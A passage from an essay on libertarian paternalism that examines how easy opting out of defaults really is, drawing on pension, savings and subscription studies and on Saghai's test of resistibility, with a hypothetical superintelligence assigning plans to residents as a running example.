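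At the heavy end of the scale, Sunstein and Thaler remark that "penalties are always prices". A motorcyclist can ride without a helmet and pay a fine if caught, and an employer and a worker can agree on a wage below the legal minimum and take the same risk. If so, almost every law leaves people free to disobey if they accept the penalty. The second step of the argument, that no option disappears, is then true of bans as well as defaults, so it can't explain why defaults respect freedom more than bans do. The explanation has to come from the third step, that opting out is easy.

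### One-click paternalism and the missing number

By the time Thaler and Sunstein published *Nudge*, they were describing a much easier exit than most of the five grades involve. Sunstein wrote in *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic* that libertarian challenges to their earlier work had greatly influenced the book. One-click paternalism, as he calls it, lets people opt out "at minimal burden or cost", for example by changing a term in a car rental contract with a stroke of the pen. Neither a 21-day period for considering a waiver nor a compulsory meeting with a pension adviser would meet that standard.

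One-click paternalism makes refusing as easy as it reasonably could be, but the number of clicks measures only the final act. The customer at the rental desk can cross out the extra insurance in a second, but she may need half an hour to work out whether her own policy already covers her. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff identify two conditions for avoiding a nudge easily. People must be able to tell that this particular nudge is affecting them, since knowing that nudges exist won't help them refuse one. They must also have the attention and self-control to resist it. This second condition is awkward for libertarian paternalists, who justify nudges by pointing out that people often lack attention and self-control. Even those who resist bear what some economists call a "psychic tax", the mental effort of working out what they want and acting on it. So people may be allowed to reverse a default with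 one click (nominal reversibility) without being able to reverse it in practice (effective reversibility).

Sunstein and Thaler never say how much an exit may cost before it stops being cheap. In the 2003 article, they say that cautious forms of libertarian paternalism impose "trivial" costs, that minimal paternalism is costless or nearly so, and that people should generally be able to avoid the designer's suggestion "easily", but they give no figure in pounds or hours and no rule for working one out. A £20 charge is high for changing a ringtone, low for changing a pension, and a serious obstacle to anyone with £30 left until payday. Saghai (2013), whom Barton and Grüne-Yanoff discuss, proposes that an influence leaves a person in control if she could easily not do the thing in question if she did not want to. This test rightly focuses on the person who wants to refuse, but someone still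 has to decide what "easily" means.

In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, Sunstein (2012) writes that institutions maintain freedom of choice when they set a default. He concedes in a footnote that this assumes opting in and opting out are both easy and "essentially costless", and that freedom of choice is limited to the extent that switching has costs. The conclusion of the 2003 argument should therefore also be a matter of degree. A default that a person can leave with one click preserves nearly all of their freedom of choice, while one that takes a year to leave preserves much less, even if the designers of both call themselves libertarian paternalists.

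### Respect and protection

Sunstein and Thaler give the opt-out two purposes. It respects the person choosing, who may know things the designer doesn't or may want to run her own life, and it protects people from designers who are confused or have bad motives. When critics object that officials can't be trusted to steer anybody, Sunstein and Thaler grant that officials make mistakes and give in to pressure, and they offer the opt-out as a "libertarian check on bad plans". They reply to those who favor compulsion that planners are human and make mistakes too, so in many settings the opt-out is a crucial safeguard even if it lets some people harm themselves.

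An opt-out has to meet one requirement to respect people's wishes and another to serve as a safeguard against mistakes. A designer owes respect to each person separately. If a resident wants a different health plan and can get it by asking, the system has respected her wish, even if everybody else keeps the default. If she can't, her neighbours' ability to switch doesn't make up for it. As a safeguard, however, the opt-out has to work for most of the people a mistake affects.

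Suppose that a planner puts 1,000 people into the wrong savings plan, which will cost each of them £500, and that leaving takes £20 worth of time. If everyone leaves, they lose £20,000 between them instead of £500,000. The opt-out works like an insurance policy on which each person pays the first £20 of any claim. Now suppose that only some people are able to leave, because the others don't notice the mistake, can't manage the procedure or have nowhere better to go. If *L* is the loss from staying, *c* is the cost of leaving and *q* is the fraction who are able to leave, the average loss per person is

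*q* × min(*L*, *c*) + (1 − *q*) × *L*,

where min(*L*, *c*) is the smaller of the two amounts, since nobody gains by paying more to leave than they would lose by staying. If a tenth of the people are able to leave, the average loss is £452, so the safeguard has prevented less than 10% of the harm. Making the exit completely free for that tenth would only bring the figure down to £450. Keeping the cost at £20 but enabling nine people in ten to leave would bring it down to £68.

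The cost of opting out still matters when it is high. If leaving costs £600, a planner can make everyone £500 worse off and nobody will gain by leaving. An opt-out also helps only if people discover the mistake in time. A worker who learns at 65 that her pension plan was bad may be free to leave it, but she can't get back the forty years of savings.

People who opt out may help those who stay, because a sudden rise in opt-outs can alert the planner, or whoever supervises the planner, that something is wrong. But this only works if the rise is large enough to notice. If 2% of people opt out in a normal year, few supervisors would investigate a rise to 2.5%.

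The safeguard is weakest against planners with bad motives, because the person who sets the default usually decides how hard it is to leave. Friedman, in *Response to Sunstein*, gives the example of "optional" fees at Oberlin College. Students paid by default for what the college considered a good cause, and they could decline if they found out that the fee was optional. Friedman asks why the college would put time and effort into making it easier for students to avoid something it thought they ought to do. The question applies to well-meaning planners as much as to selfish ones. It applies especially to planners who follow Sunstein and Thaler's suggestion that they might favour the default with the fewest opt-outs, because they could improve their results on that measure by making it harder to opt out.

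An opt-out is therefore a more reliable check if someone other than the planner controls how easy it is to use. Another option is to stop the planner from setting a recommended default. In a 2012 paper, Sunstein favours active choosing over a single default for everyone when the designers are ill-informed or untrustworthy and people's situations differ. Active choosing protects people from a bad default, though they may still choose badly.

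If a planner never made mistakes and had no bad motives, residents would not need an opt-out for protection. The objection to compulsion that planners are human too would not apply to such a superintelligence. Residents could still ask for respect, and they would need some way of knowing that the system was as reliable as it appeared.

### Sunstein's position in 2026

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) describes when an opt-out is worth having. He divides the debate into three camps. Coercive paternalists think that evidence of human error strengthens the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists prefer warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment. Antipaternalists would at most help people become better at making decisions, for instance by teaching them about finance. Sunstein argues that each camp can be right on welfare grounds, depending on the people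 concerned. If people differ, libertarian paternalism often has significant advantages over coercion. The welfare case for coercion is stronger if all or most people make mistakes, and antipaternalism makes a good deal of sense if people differ, are adequately informed and are free from bias.

This develops the earlier position more than it reverses it. In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler allowed that a designer could sometimes impose significant costs on people who refuse, or deny them a choice. They wanted a presumption in favour of free choice where no third parties were affected, to be overridden only if people's choices were demonstrably bad for them. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein still prefers nudges and says that people who reject one may well have good reasons. He also accepts some mandates and bans that protect people from their own mistakes, and mentions seat-belt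 laws as one that a libertarian paternalist could support.

The same essay distinguishes first-order agency, which is making choices, from second-order agency, which is choosing whether to make them. If someone would rather not pick a pension plan, Sunstein thinks we should be inclined to respect that preference, and that doing so isn't paternalistic. This defence of defaults doesn't depend on the designer knowing best. It covers people who have decided to leave a matter to someone else, but not those who never realised there was anything to decide.

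The welfare argument for opt-outs depends heavily on differences between people. A single rule will suit some of them badly, and an opt-out lets them escape it. Sunstein predicted in 2012 that institutions would increasingly fit defaults to individuals. He thought accurate personalised defaults could have most of the benefits of active choosing without the burden, at least if the designers were trustworthy and people could still opt out. A superintelligence might fit a health plan to each resident so well that hardly anyone would be better off with another. The case for an easy opt-out would then rest much less on welfare and much more on respect for residents who want to refuse a plan that suits them.

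## What opting out costs and how it is measured

Some American employers leave new staff out of the pension plan unless they phone the provider to join, while others enrol everyone unless they phone to leave. In slides for *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2019) compares membership after a year. About 50% of staff belong to the plan where they have to phone to join, and more than 90% where they have to phone to leave. The call is much the same in both cases, and few people would give up a pension, or accept one they didn't want, just to avoid it. So the final act of opting out can be a small part of why people stay with the default.

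### The parts of an opt-out cost

Someone who leaves a default has to get through four stages, and there may be a further price at the end:

- *noticing* that a default applies to her and that she could have something else;
- *learning* what the alternatives are and how to get them;
- *deciding* whether any of them is better for her;
- *acting*, by making the call or completing the forms;
- *consequences* that the designer attaches to leaving, such as a fee or a lost benefit.

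Learning, deciding and acting correspond to the search, evaluation and implementation costs that Shahab and Lades describe. Noticing comes before all of these.

Losses at each stage compound. If 100 people would be better off leaving, and each of the first four stages stops a fifth of those who reach it, only 41 leave. A designer who inspected any one stage would see four in five people get through, and might conclude that the exit worked well.

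Unlike the other parts, consequences would remain even if leaving took no effort. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes a savings account for employees of an Afghan phone company. Employees could withdraw money electronically at any time, but anyone who did so in the first six months lost the employer's matching payments. A worker who had saved $300 with a 50% match would have lost $150 by making a withdrawal that took a few seconds.

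### Inferring the cost from the people who stay

Researchers can rarely watch people notice or decide. Economists therefore tend to combine the parts into a single cost, *k*, and infer it from behaviour. If *u*(*d*) is what the default is worth to a person and *u*(*x*\*) is what her best alternative is worth, she leaves when

*u*(*x*\*) − *u*(*d*) > *k*.

Suppose that 1,000 workers would each gain from leaving a default, with gains spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If 250 of them stay, the cost of leaving, *k*, is about $250, because a quarter of the workers have less than that to gain. But if a researcher wrongly believed that the gains ran up to $8,000, they would estimate *k* at $2,000 from the same 250 stayers. The accuracy of the estimate of *k* therefore depends on how accurately the researcher estimates the gains.

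Researchers also need to separate people who stay because leaving is difficult from those who like the default. They usually do this by comparing similar people who face different defaults. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea did so at an American company that had begun to enrol new staff in its retirement plan automatically, at a contribution rate of 3% of pay. Workers hired before and after the change had the same plan and the same reasons to save, so any large difference in what they chose was probably due to the default. The rise in enrolment from 49% to 86% that Sunstein and Thaler report comes from this study.

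*Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews field studies in which automatic enrolment raised participation by between 26 and 91 percentage points within a year. According to the review, it had less effect on how much people saved, raising the average contribution by 1.1% of pay after three to 15 months and by only 0.5% after 26 months. A default can also hold down the savings of people who would otherwise have chosen a higher rate.

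If the threshold model is right, more people should opt out when the default is worse for them. Beshears and colleagues examined a British firm that enrolled its staff at 12% of pay, far above the usual 3%. The firm did not match contributions on the first 12% of pay but fully matched the next 6%, so hardly anyone had a good reason to contribute exactly 12%. A year after joining, 25% of employees were still at the default, compared with roughly half in plans with lower defaults.

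Yet 66% of the same firm's employees had kept the default investments. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people had some idea how much they wanted to save but little idea how to invest it, which would make choosing investments harder. The default investments may also have suited many of them. The people still contributing 12% earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have predicted. The researchers conclude that this is at least partly because low earners faced higher barriers to making an active decision.

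Under other theories of defaults, a higher default should leave fewer people at the lowest contribution rates, because people might dislike giving up more of their pay than the default takes (loss aversion) or the default might pull their idea of the right rate toward itself (anchoring). The threshold model predicts the opposite. A worker who would like to save 1% may put up with a default of 3%, but if her employer raises it to 6%, she may think it worth the trouble to switch to 1%. Choukhmane tests this in *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, using 101 American plans that raised their defaults. Each extra percentage point on the default lowered participation by about 0.6 points and raised the share of workers saving something, but less than the old default, by about 1.2 points. Both effects are small, but in the direction the threshold model predicts.

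### $250 or $2,000

Early estimates of *k* were surprisingly high, given that the effort avoided was a phone call and some thinking. Blumenstock and colleagues quote a calculation by the economist Stefano DellaVigna about a worker who earns $40,000, is not enrolled by default, and has an employer that adds 50 cents to each dollar she saves. Staying out of the plan loses her $1,200 a year in matching payments, so if she is rational, *k* must be at least that much. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compare several explanations of why people keep the defaults in American workplace pensions, and estimate an average opt-out cost of around $2,000.

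In the published version of the paper on saving dynamics, Choukhmane (2025) fits the behaviour of American workers with a cost of only about $250. It differs from earlier calculations mainly in what workers lose by waiting. Those calculations treated a year's matching payments as gone for good, but someone who saves nothing this year can save more next year. Suppose that an employer matches half of what a worker saves, up to 6% of her pay. On a salary of $40,000, she earns two matching payments of $600 if she saves 3% in each of two years, or one of $1,200 if she saves nothing in the first year and 6% in the second. If she intends to catch up, delay costs her far less than it seems to, and a much smaller *k* can explain why she delays.

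Workers who joined before their employer introduced automatic enrolment do seem to catch up. A 2019 draft by Choukhmane compares people at 34 firms who joined in the year before the change with those who joined in the year after. By the end of the third year, the median worker in each group had contributed about the same amount in total. Fitting the model to these data gave an opt-out cost of $254, with a standard error of $11.

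The draft's estimate also depends on its assumptions. With data from only the first year of employment, it was $226. When Choukhmane assumed that workers could never change their contribution after starting a job, the same data implied $752. Letting them withdraw their savings without penalty when unemployed gave $607, because easier access makes the savings more valuable and workers lose more by not saving. Similar corrections have lowered the figures for other decisions. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) mentions two studies of health insurance in which the estimated cost of switching plans fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once the researchers allowed for people who weren't paying attention. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) estimates a cost of $160 for changing the investments in an American workplace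 pension.

The smaller figures are more believable, but $250 is still not a measurement of hassle. It is the cost that makes a model of rational savers behave like real ones, so it includes the effect of whatever the model leaves out, such as inattention and procrastination. Choukhmane also assumes that *k* is the same for everybody, which makes it a heavier burden for people who earn less. $250 is most of a week's pay for someone who earns $15,000 a year, and less than a day's pay for someone who earns $100,000. Among workers who were in the plan, the lowest paid were 40 percentage points more likely than the highest paid to stay at the default rate. A version of the model in which the cost rose in proportion to earnings did not fit this pattern.

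### How a small cost stops people indefinitely

A person with a busy week may reasonably leave the pension forms until a free weekend. But people also put off tasks they would be better off doing at once, and then put them off again. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin attribute this to *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens today.

Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a person gives to everything after today. A β of 0.8 means that $10 tomorrow feels like $8 now, and so does $10 next month. Suppose that leaving a default costs her *c* on the day she does it and brings her *g* a day from the following day onwards. If she waits until tomorrow, the cost will feel like β*c* instead of *c*, a saving of (1 − β)*c*. She will also lose one day's benefit, which feels like β*g*. She therefore acts today only if β*g* > (1 − β)*c*, or

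*c* < β*g* / (1 − β).

With β = 0.8 and *g* = $2, the ceiling is $8. If the task takes $20 worth of time and trouble, waiting a day makes that cost feel $4 smaller and loses a benefit that feels like $1.60, so she decides to do it tomorrow. The next day she faces the same choice and puts it off again. If she keeps believing that she will act the next day, she never does the task and loses $730 a year in benefits.

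How long she delays depends on whether she can foresee this. If she knows her own habits, she realises that not acting today may lead to a long delay. In this example she would accept a delay of two days, which costs her $3.20 in present terms, but not three days, which costs her $4.80, so she does the task within two days. Rabin and O'Donoghue show that when a task's costs are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only people who are naive about it.

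The formula does not include the $730. A naive person compares acting today only with acting tomorrow, so she counts a single day's benefit and can keep neglecting a decision that matters enormously over a lifetime. The formula also implies that reducing friction may have no effect at first and then a large one. Cutting the cost of the task from $20 to $9 would not change this person's behavior, but cutting it to $7 would lead her to act today.

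A deadline would work too. If today were her last chance for a year, she would compare $20 now with a benefit that feels like $584, and she would act. She never faces a last chance if she has the right to leave at any time, though that right sounds more generous. The residents of the superintelligence's country have this kind of right.

O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in *Choice and Procrastination* that more choice can make matters worse. Suppose that a resident could switch to a decent health plan at a cost of $5 and be $2 a day better off. With a β of 0.8, she would do it today. Now suppose the designer adds an excellent plan that would make her $3 a day better off but takes $20 worth of effort to choose. She can switch only once, and over a year the excellent plan is clearly worth more, so she passes over the decent plan and intends to choose the excellent one tomorrow. But for a benefit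 of $3 a day, the most effort she will undertake today is $12 worth, so she never switches and stays on the default plan.

### Separating the causes in Afghanistan

The threshold model does not distinguish a forgotten pension form from a confusing one. Blumenstock and colleagues ran an experiment to separate such causes. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which already paid its staff through their phones. In 2015, the 949 employees in the experiment received the savings account described above. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at 0% or 5% of salary and the company's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved. Anyone could change their contribution by telling the personnel department in person or by phone, email or text message.

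Two months later, 68% of the employees with the 5% default were contributing, compared with 28% of those with the zero default. This gap of 40 percentage points was about as large as the effect of a 50% match. Among employees with no match, 48% contributed under the 5% default and 1% under the zero default.

The researchers then tried to dislodge people from their defaults, using a different method for each possible cause.

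| Possible cause | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the default as the employer's advice | Assigned the defaults by an open lottery | Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5% rate |
| The effort of acting | Let employees switch with a call or a message | Over 70% knew they could switch by phone, but the default effect was still large |
| Failing to notice | Made monthly survey calls to some employees and sent reminders to others | 3 of 441 switched after a survey and 6 of 224 after a reminder |
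| The difficulty of deciding | Offered a phone consultation about how much to save | 54 of 469 switched |
| Procrastination | Measured present bias with real payments | Employees with more present bias were more likely to stay |

Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the default worked mainly because people found it hard to think through how much to save, and because present bias made them put it off. Employees could skip any part of the consultation, and 47 of the 54 who switched had asked for help calculating what they would save at different rates. Employees at the ninetieth percentile of β, who showed no present bias, were 9 percentage points less likely to stay at the default than those at the tenth, who showed strong present bias.

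The evidence on deciding is suggestive but not conclusive. Employees who asked for the calculations may already have been more inclined to switch. The consultation also let them change their rate during the call, so it removed the effort of acting as well as that of doing the sums. Almost nine in ten of those offered help kept their existing rate, though many of the people who most wanted to change had already done so in the first few weeks. The small response to reminders doesn't show that noticing generally takes little effort, because Roshan had already trained every employee for an hour and sent them all a message each payday, which left little for a reminder to add.

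After the six months, the company stopped the matching payments and required every employee to say whether they wanted to save from then on. Only one of the 161 employees with a zero default and no match had joined in the first two pay periods. When asked, 34% of that group said yes, compared with 50% of the employees who had also received no match but had started with the 5% default. The gap had shrunk from 47 points to 16. Most of the people who had done nothing under the zero default didn't want the account, but a third of them did when asked. The remaining gap suggests that the default had also changed what people wanted, since those who had been saving were more likely to think they could afford to.

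A required choice had a similar effect in the United States. Carroll and colleagues found that initial enrolment in a pension plan was 28 percentage points higher when new employees had to decide whether to join than under an ordinary opt-in. Three months after being hired, the employees who had to decide had savings rates similar to those that opt-in employees would take three years to reach.

### Subscriptions that nobody cancels

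Roshan had no reason to want its employees to overlook the default, but a company that sells subscriptions earns money when customers forget to cancel. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimate how much. A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels it. But when her payment card expires or goes missing, the subscription usually ends unless she enters the new card's details. This briefly reverses the default for reasons unrelated to how much she likes the service.

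The researchers followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten American services. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 8 percentage points a month in the two months around a card's replacement, compared with about 2 in other months. Customers' purchases of groceries and petrol soon returned to normal, which suggests that they had not simply moved their spending to another card.

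Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these figures. In the first, customers cancel a service they no longer value only in months when they happen to think about it. The estimated chance that they think about it averaged 18% a month, or about once every five or six months. In the second, customers always pay attention but cancelling has a cost. Forgetting to cancel raised sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers by an average of 87% in the first model, and the cost of cancelling raised it by an average of 120% in the second. The effect varied widely between services. In the first model, revenue rose by only 14% for one service, while the average subscription to another lasted 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 if customers had been fully attentive.

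The data can't show which model is right, though the researchers think inattention probably matters more. The data also can't show how much a seller's cancellation page contributed, because card replacements reveal only the combined cost of renewing and cancelling. The estimates also hold the original subscribers and the prices fixed. In a newspaper experiment the researchers cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically, so some customers foresee the problem and avoid it.

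For regulators, the choice of model makes little difference to the estimated effect of a renewal rule. If companies had to ask customers every six months whether they wanted to continue, and end the subscription if they didn't answer, the extra revenue would fall by 45% in one model and 48% in the other. A simpler cancellation page would help people who had already decided to leave, but not those who had forgotten they were paying.

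### Real losses and mistakes

A *k* of $2,000 means that people behave as if leaving cost them $2,000. Goldin and Reck call this an "as-if" cost, because it describes what people do without settling what they would lose by leaving. They write the welfare of a person who leaves for her best alternative as

*u*(*x*\*) − π*k*,

where π is the share of the as-if cost that is a real loss to her. If she correctly judges that working through the options would be exhausting, π is 1. If she expects it to take ten hours and it would take two, π is 0.2. If she stays because it never occurred to her to leave, π is 0. An economist who saw only her choices could not tell these cases apart.

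Procrastination can make the as-if cost far larger than the real cost. The woman who never gets round to her $20 task gives up $730 a year, so an observer who assumed she was rational would conclude that the task cost her more than $730. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Goldin and Reck show that for a completely naive procrastinator the as-if cost is unlimited, and the real share of that cost falls to zero. The task still has a real cost of $20, but that figure is a poor guide to whether she will act.

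A designer who wants to help has to take a view on π, the share of the as-if cost that is real. Suppose workers would each gain $300 by choosing their own savings rate, but all stay with the default because the as-if cost is $2,000. If that cost is entirely real, making them choose would leave each worker $1,700 worse off. If only $20 of it is real, making them choose would leave each worker $280 better off.

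Using data from one American pension plan, Goldin and Reck find that the best policy changes when 8% of the as-if cost is real, or about $160 for the median employee. If less than that is real, the best policy is to get everyone to make a choice. If more is real, it is to set the default that the fewest people will leave, which is the rule of thumb Sunstein and Thaler suggested. The case for making people choose is also weaker if they tend to choose badly.

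Economists disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Bernheim and colleagues wrote that virtually any default could be best, depending on one's theory of behaviour and view of welfare. In the published version, they still find reasonably robust arguments for setting the default at either the highest contribution rate that the employer matches or, surprisingly, zero. Goldin and Reck reply that the best default looks stable across theories only as long as nobody considers making people choose. Once that is possible, the planner has to ask whether the costs of opting out are real.

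It is hard to see what experiment could answer the question. The Afghan results suggest that mental effort kept many employees at their default, but they don't measure how unpleasant that effort would have been. Goldin and Reck doubt that there is a convincing test for π, partly because different people may stay for different reasons.

The dispute affects what it means to call an exit easy. The real cost, π*k*, is the loss people bear when they leave. The as-if cost, *k*, is how much a person must stand to gain before she leaves. A designer who wanted to advertise an easy exit could truthfully quote the real cost. But if residents behave as if asking for a different health plan cost $2,000, a resident who keeps her plan has shown only that she would gain less than $2,000 by switching, whether that $2,000 is real hardship or entirely a mistake.

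The distinction affects the remedy. If the cost of opting out is real, the designer can reduce it by removing steps or doing more of the work for people. If the apparent cost mostly reflects a mistake, the steps may already be as simple as possible, and people may need a deadline or a direct question instead.

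## Why people stay when leaving is easy

A resident who can drop her assigned health plan with one sentence may still keep it for years, even if another plan would suit her better. Procrastination alone can be enough to make her stay, which weakens the libertarian paternalists' defence of defaults.

### Permission to leave and the ability to leave

Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that whether people can undo a nudge in practice matters more than whether they are formally free to, especially if their biases are as powerful as libertarian paternalists say. Those biases include anchoring, framing (being swayed by how options are presented) and status quo bias (preferring whatever is already in place).

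The objection goes roughly like this:

1. A default changes what people end up with because of biases such as these.
2. The biases don't disappear once the default is in place. They also affect anyone who wonders whether to undo it.
3. The stronger they are, the fewer people will leave a default that is bad for them, even if leaving takes one click.
4. The right to undo a default therefore protects people least where the default influences them most.

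Libertarian paternalists can't easily deny the first step, because their case for defaults depends on it. The stronger the biases are, the more people a good default will help, and the fewer people will use the opt-out to escape a bad one. Rebonato adds that traditional paternalism is more coercive but also more transparent. A worker whom the law compels to save knows about the compulsion, but one whose employer enrolled her by default may not realise that anyone made a decision.

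Defenders can reply that many people who stay are content. For example, most of the Afghan employees who were not enrolled in the savings scheme by default, and were offered no employer match, turned it down when the company later asked them. Others have sensibly left the choice to someone else, which Sunstein would call an exercise of second-order agency. Someone who leaves pension decisions to an employer she trusts has not lost control of her pension in any way she minds.

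Another reply is that biases don't affect everyone equally. Most new staff at the British firm with the 12% pension default switched away from that default within a year. Status quo bias may mostly affect people who have little to gain by switching, in which case step 3 would describe a small loss. But those who stayed at 12% tended to be lower paid, and were not simply the people with the least at stake.

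People who stay with a default are not always content with it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis 2013) cites a survey by Jeffrey Brown, Anne Farrell and Scott Weisbenner of employees who had ended up in the default version of a retirement plan. About 38% said they had never got around to choosing, 28% that they lacked information about the options, 19% that they did not know they could choose, and 13% that they did not expect to stay in the job long enough to benefit. Employees could give more than one reason, so the figures can't be added up. Those who expected to leave the job had a good reason to do nothing, and defenders of defaults can fairly count them in their favor. Those who did not know they could choose had no effective way out, however simple the form was.

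The replies show that some people who stay with a default want it. But they don't answer Rebonato's objection, because they don't show that an easy exit is enough to ensure that people who stay want the default.

### What makes an influence easy to resist

One response is to require more of a nudge than an easy exit. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) proposes that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves people with at least the options they had before and is "substantially noncontrolling". This is Saghai's term for the test already mentioned, that a person could easily not go along if she did not want to.

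Saghai then says what "easily" requires. A person can easily resist an influence when all of the following are true:

- she has the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her;
- she has the capacity to inhibit the inclination that the influence has triggered;
- neither the influence nor her circumstances would significantly undermine her using those capacities with relatively little effort.

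In practice, the third condition rules out the most. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and submission to perceived authority among the things that weaken people's attention and self-control. For a policy that affects many people, the test is whether an average member of the group could resist without unusual skill. Saghai's example of a failure is a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers keep all their options, and some will see through the trick, but resisting it isn't easy. Saghai calls an influence like this a "behavioural prod" instead of a nudge.

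By this standard, the ease of the final click is only a small part of what matters. A one-click exit may fail the test if it appears when a person is tired and in a hurry. Perceived authority is a particular problem with a superintelligence, because residents who know that it understands medicine far better than they do might find it hard to refuse a health plan, even if it never pressed them to keep it.

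Saghai also allows that an influence can pass the test and still be unacceptable. Some choices, such as certain decisions about reproduction and the end of life, matter so much to running one's own life that they may need stronger protection, while a more controlling influence could be fine for choices that matter very little. Where to live, and near whom, seems closer to the more important kind, so a default home might need more protection than an exit that the average resident finds easy.

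### Can a powerful default be easy to resist?

If nudges work because people don't stop to think, it is hard to see how they could easily resist them. Some critics go further and hold that the more people a nudge moves, the harder it must be to resist.

Saghai argues that people do many things without deliberating, but unconscious processes monitor the results and alert them when something conflicts with their aims. *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, a later reply to critics, compares this to riding a bicycle on autopilot and suddenly noticing a problem on the road. A nudge can therefore influence people who aren't thinking about it, and they can still resist it when they have a firm reason to object. The original article limits this claim to people whose preferences, goals or beliefs are strong and settled enough.

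Why people stay also depends on what they wanted beforehand. Saghai says an influence can *counter* what a person wants, *facilitate* it by removing an obstacle, or *shape* a preference where she had none. The same policy can affect people differently. Giving patients generic drugs by default counters the wishes of those who prefer famous brands, and facilitates the wishes of those who would like generics but don't know their names.

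Suppose that 25 of 100 residents would join a savings plan if they had to ask, but 85 are in it when the system enrols everyone. The default has added 60 people. If those 60 had always meant to save but never got round to it, the default has helped them, and the 15 who objected have left. If the 60 don't want the plan but can't bring themselves to leave, the default is hard to resist. Enrolment is the same in both cases, so neither the size of the effect nor how easy it is to leave proves how hard the default is to resist.

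A third possibility is that the 60 had no view about saving at all. Saghai's test depends on what would happen if a person did not want to go along, and someone with no preference has no basis for resisting. In the original article, Saghai concludes that influences that create preferences from nothing don't qualify as nudges, but the later reply accepts a critic's point that they may or may not be easily resistible. This leaves a large gap if many people have never thought about the things that defaults settle for them. A child who grows up with an assigned savings rate and comes to see it as normal might never want to leave, and the test can't be used to determine whether that matters.

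### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

Saghai's first condition is that people must be able to become aware of the pressure on them, and Barton and Grüne-Yanoff make a similar demand. De Marco and Douglas (2023) disagree in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. They imagine a chief executive, Giovanni, who wants his staff to buy the more expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria. He has the snacks put at eye level and tells none of the office staff why.

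Liliana, who is on a diet, sees the unhealthy food and is tempted, partly because of where it is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves it. She doesn't know that position affects what people choose or that anyone arranged the food on purpose, and she could not easily have found out. De Marco and Douglas conclude that she resisted the nudge anyway, and easily. Her colleague Jacob, who has avoided unhealthy food for years, looks for something healthier without feeling any temptation.

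An opponent could say that Liliana resisted only her own craving, and that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistibility would then matter much less morally. Suppose the cafeteria had put the healthy food at eye level instead, and a diner who wanted cake had easily taken the cake. If she hadn't known about the arrangement, she couldn't have intended to defy it, so on the opponent's definition the nudge would have been hard for her to resist. That hardly seems a strong objection to the arrangement.

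De Marco and Douglas separate facts about the environment, such as where the food is, from facts about its effect on diners and the designer's intentions. They argue that Liliana, the diner in their example, can do without knowing the effects or the intentions. They are right that people can refuse a default without understanding its psychology, but Liliana did know that there was other food. Someone who doesn't know they have a choice, like the 19% in the retirement survey, is in a different position. A superintelligence could therefore offer residents an easy exit without explaining why defaults influence them, as long as they knew the exit existed.

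Explaining a nudge may not weaken it. De Marco and Douglas report that the limited research so far has often found that knowing about a nudge doesn't change its effect. They also describe how disclosure could make a default harder to refuse. If an employer announces that it enrolled everyone in a pension because this raises savings, employees may take that as a credible recommendation.

### Defaults as advice

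People sometimes treat a default as advice even when nobody has said it is. In the retirement survey, 20% of those who stayed with the default said they did so partly because they believed their employer had endorsed it. Willis notes that people are especially likely to read a default this way when its designer seems to have their interests at heart, as an employer or a government might. They may also assume that most people choose the default. But it may have been set years ago, or suit the company that provides the benefits.

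People who take a default as advice would stay with it even if leaving cost nothing. In the threshold model, an easier exit lowers *k*, the cost of leaving, but advice changes how much a person expects to gain by leaving. Suppose a worker would have picked a savings rate of 3% but finds that her employer has set it at 6%. If she concludes that the employer's experts know something she doesn't, she now expects to lose by switching to 3%, so she will stay at 6% even when *k* is zero.

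Willis describes an experiment that removed nearly every reason for staying with a default. Leaving was easy, free and obvious, the subjects had to decide on the spot, and they had no reason to read the default as advice. The default had little or no effect on what they chose. The experiment can't show how much of the usual effect comes from advice, because it removed the other causes too. In Afghanistan, where employees knew that a lottery had set their defaults, the effect was still large. So defaults can be powerful even when people don't take them as advice, and making it effortless to leave removes only one of the reasons people stay.

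Keeping a default may be sensible. The legal scholars Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) point out in *Rethinking Nudge* that if a benevolent employer knew exactly what was best for each employee, it could give everyone the right default, and nobody would need to learn anything or opt out. But if employees wrongly believed that their employer was benevolent, they would also learn nothing, keep the default, and be worse off. Employees would behave the same way in both cases, so a high rate of acceptance can't show whether people's trust is justified.

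If residents know that a superintelligence has studied each of them, every plan it assigns will look like a recommendation from an expert who knows them personally, whether or not it meant to give advice. The better its record, the more reason they have to stay, and the less practice they get at judging for themselves. This would be true however easy the system made it to leave. Their deference could still be real, provided that they had some good grounds for their trust and would leave if they came to disagree.

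### Slippery defaults

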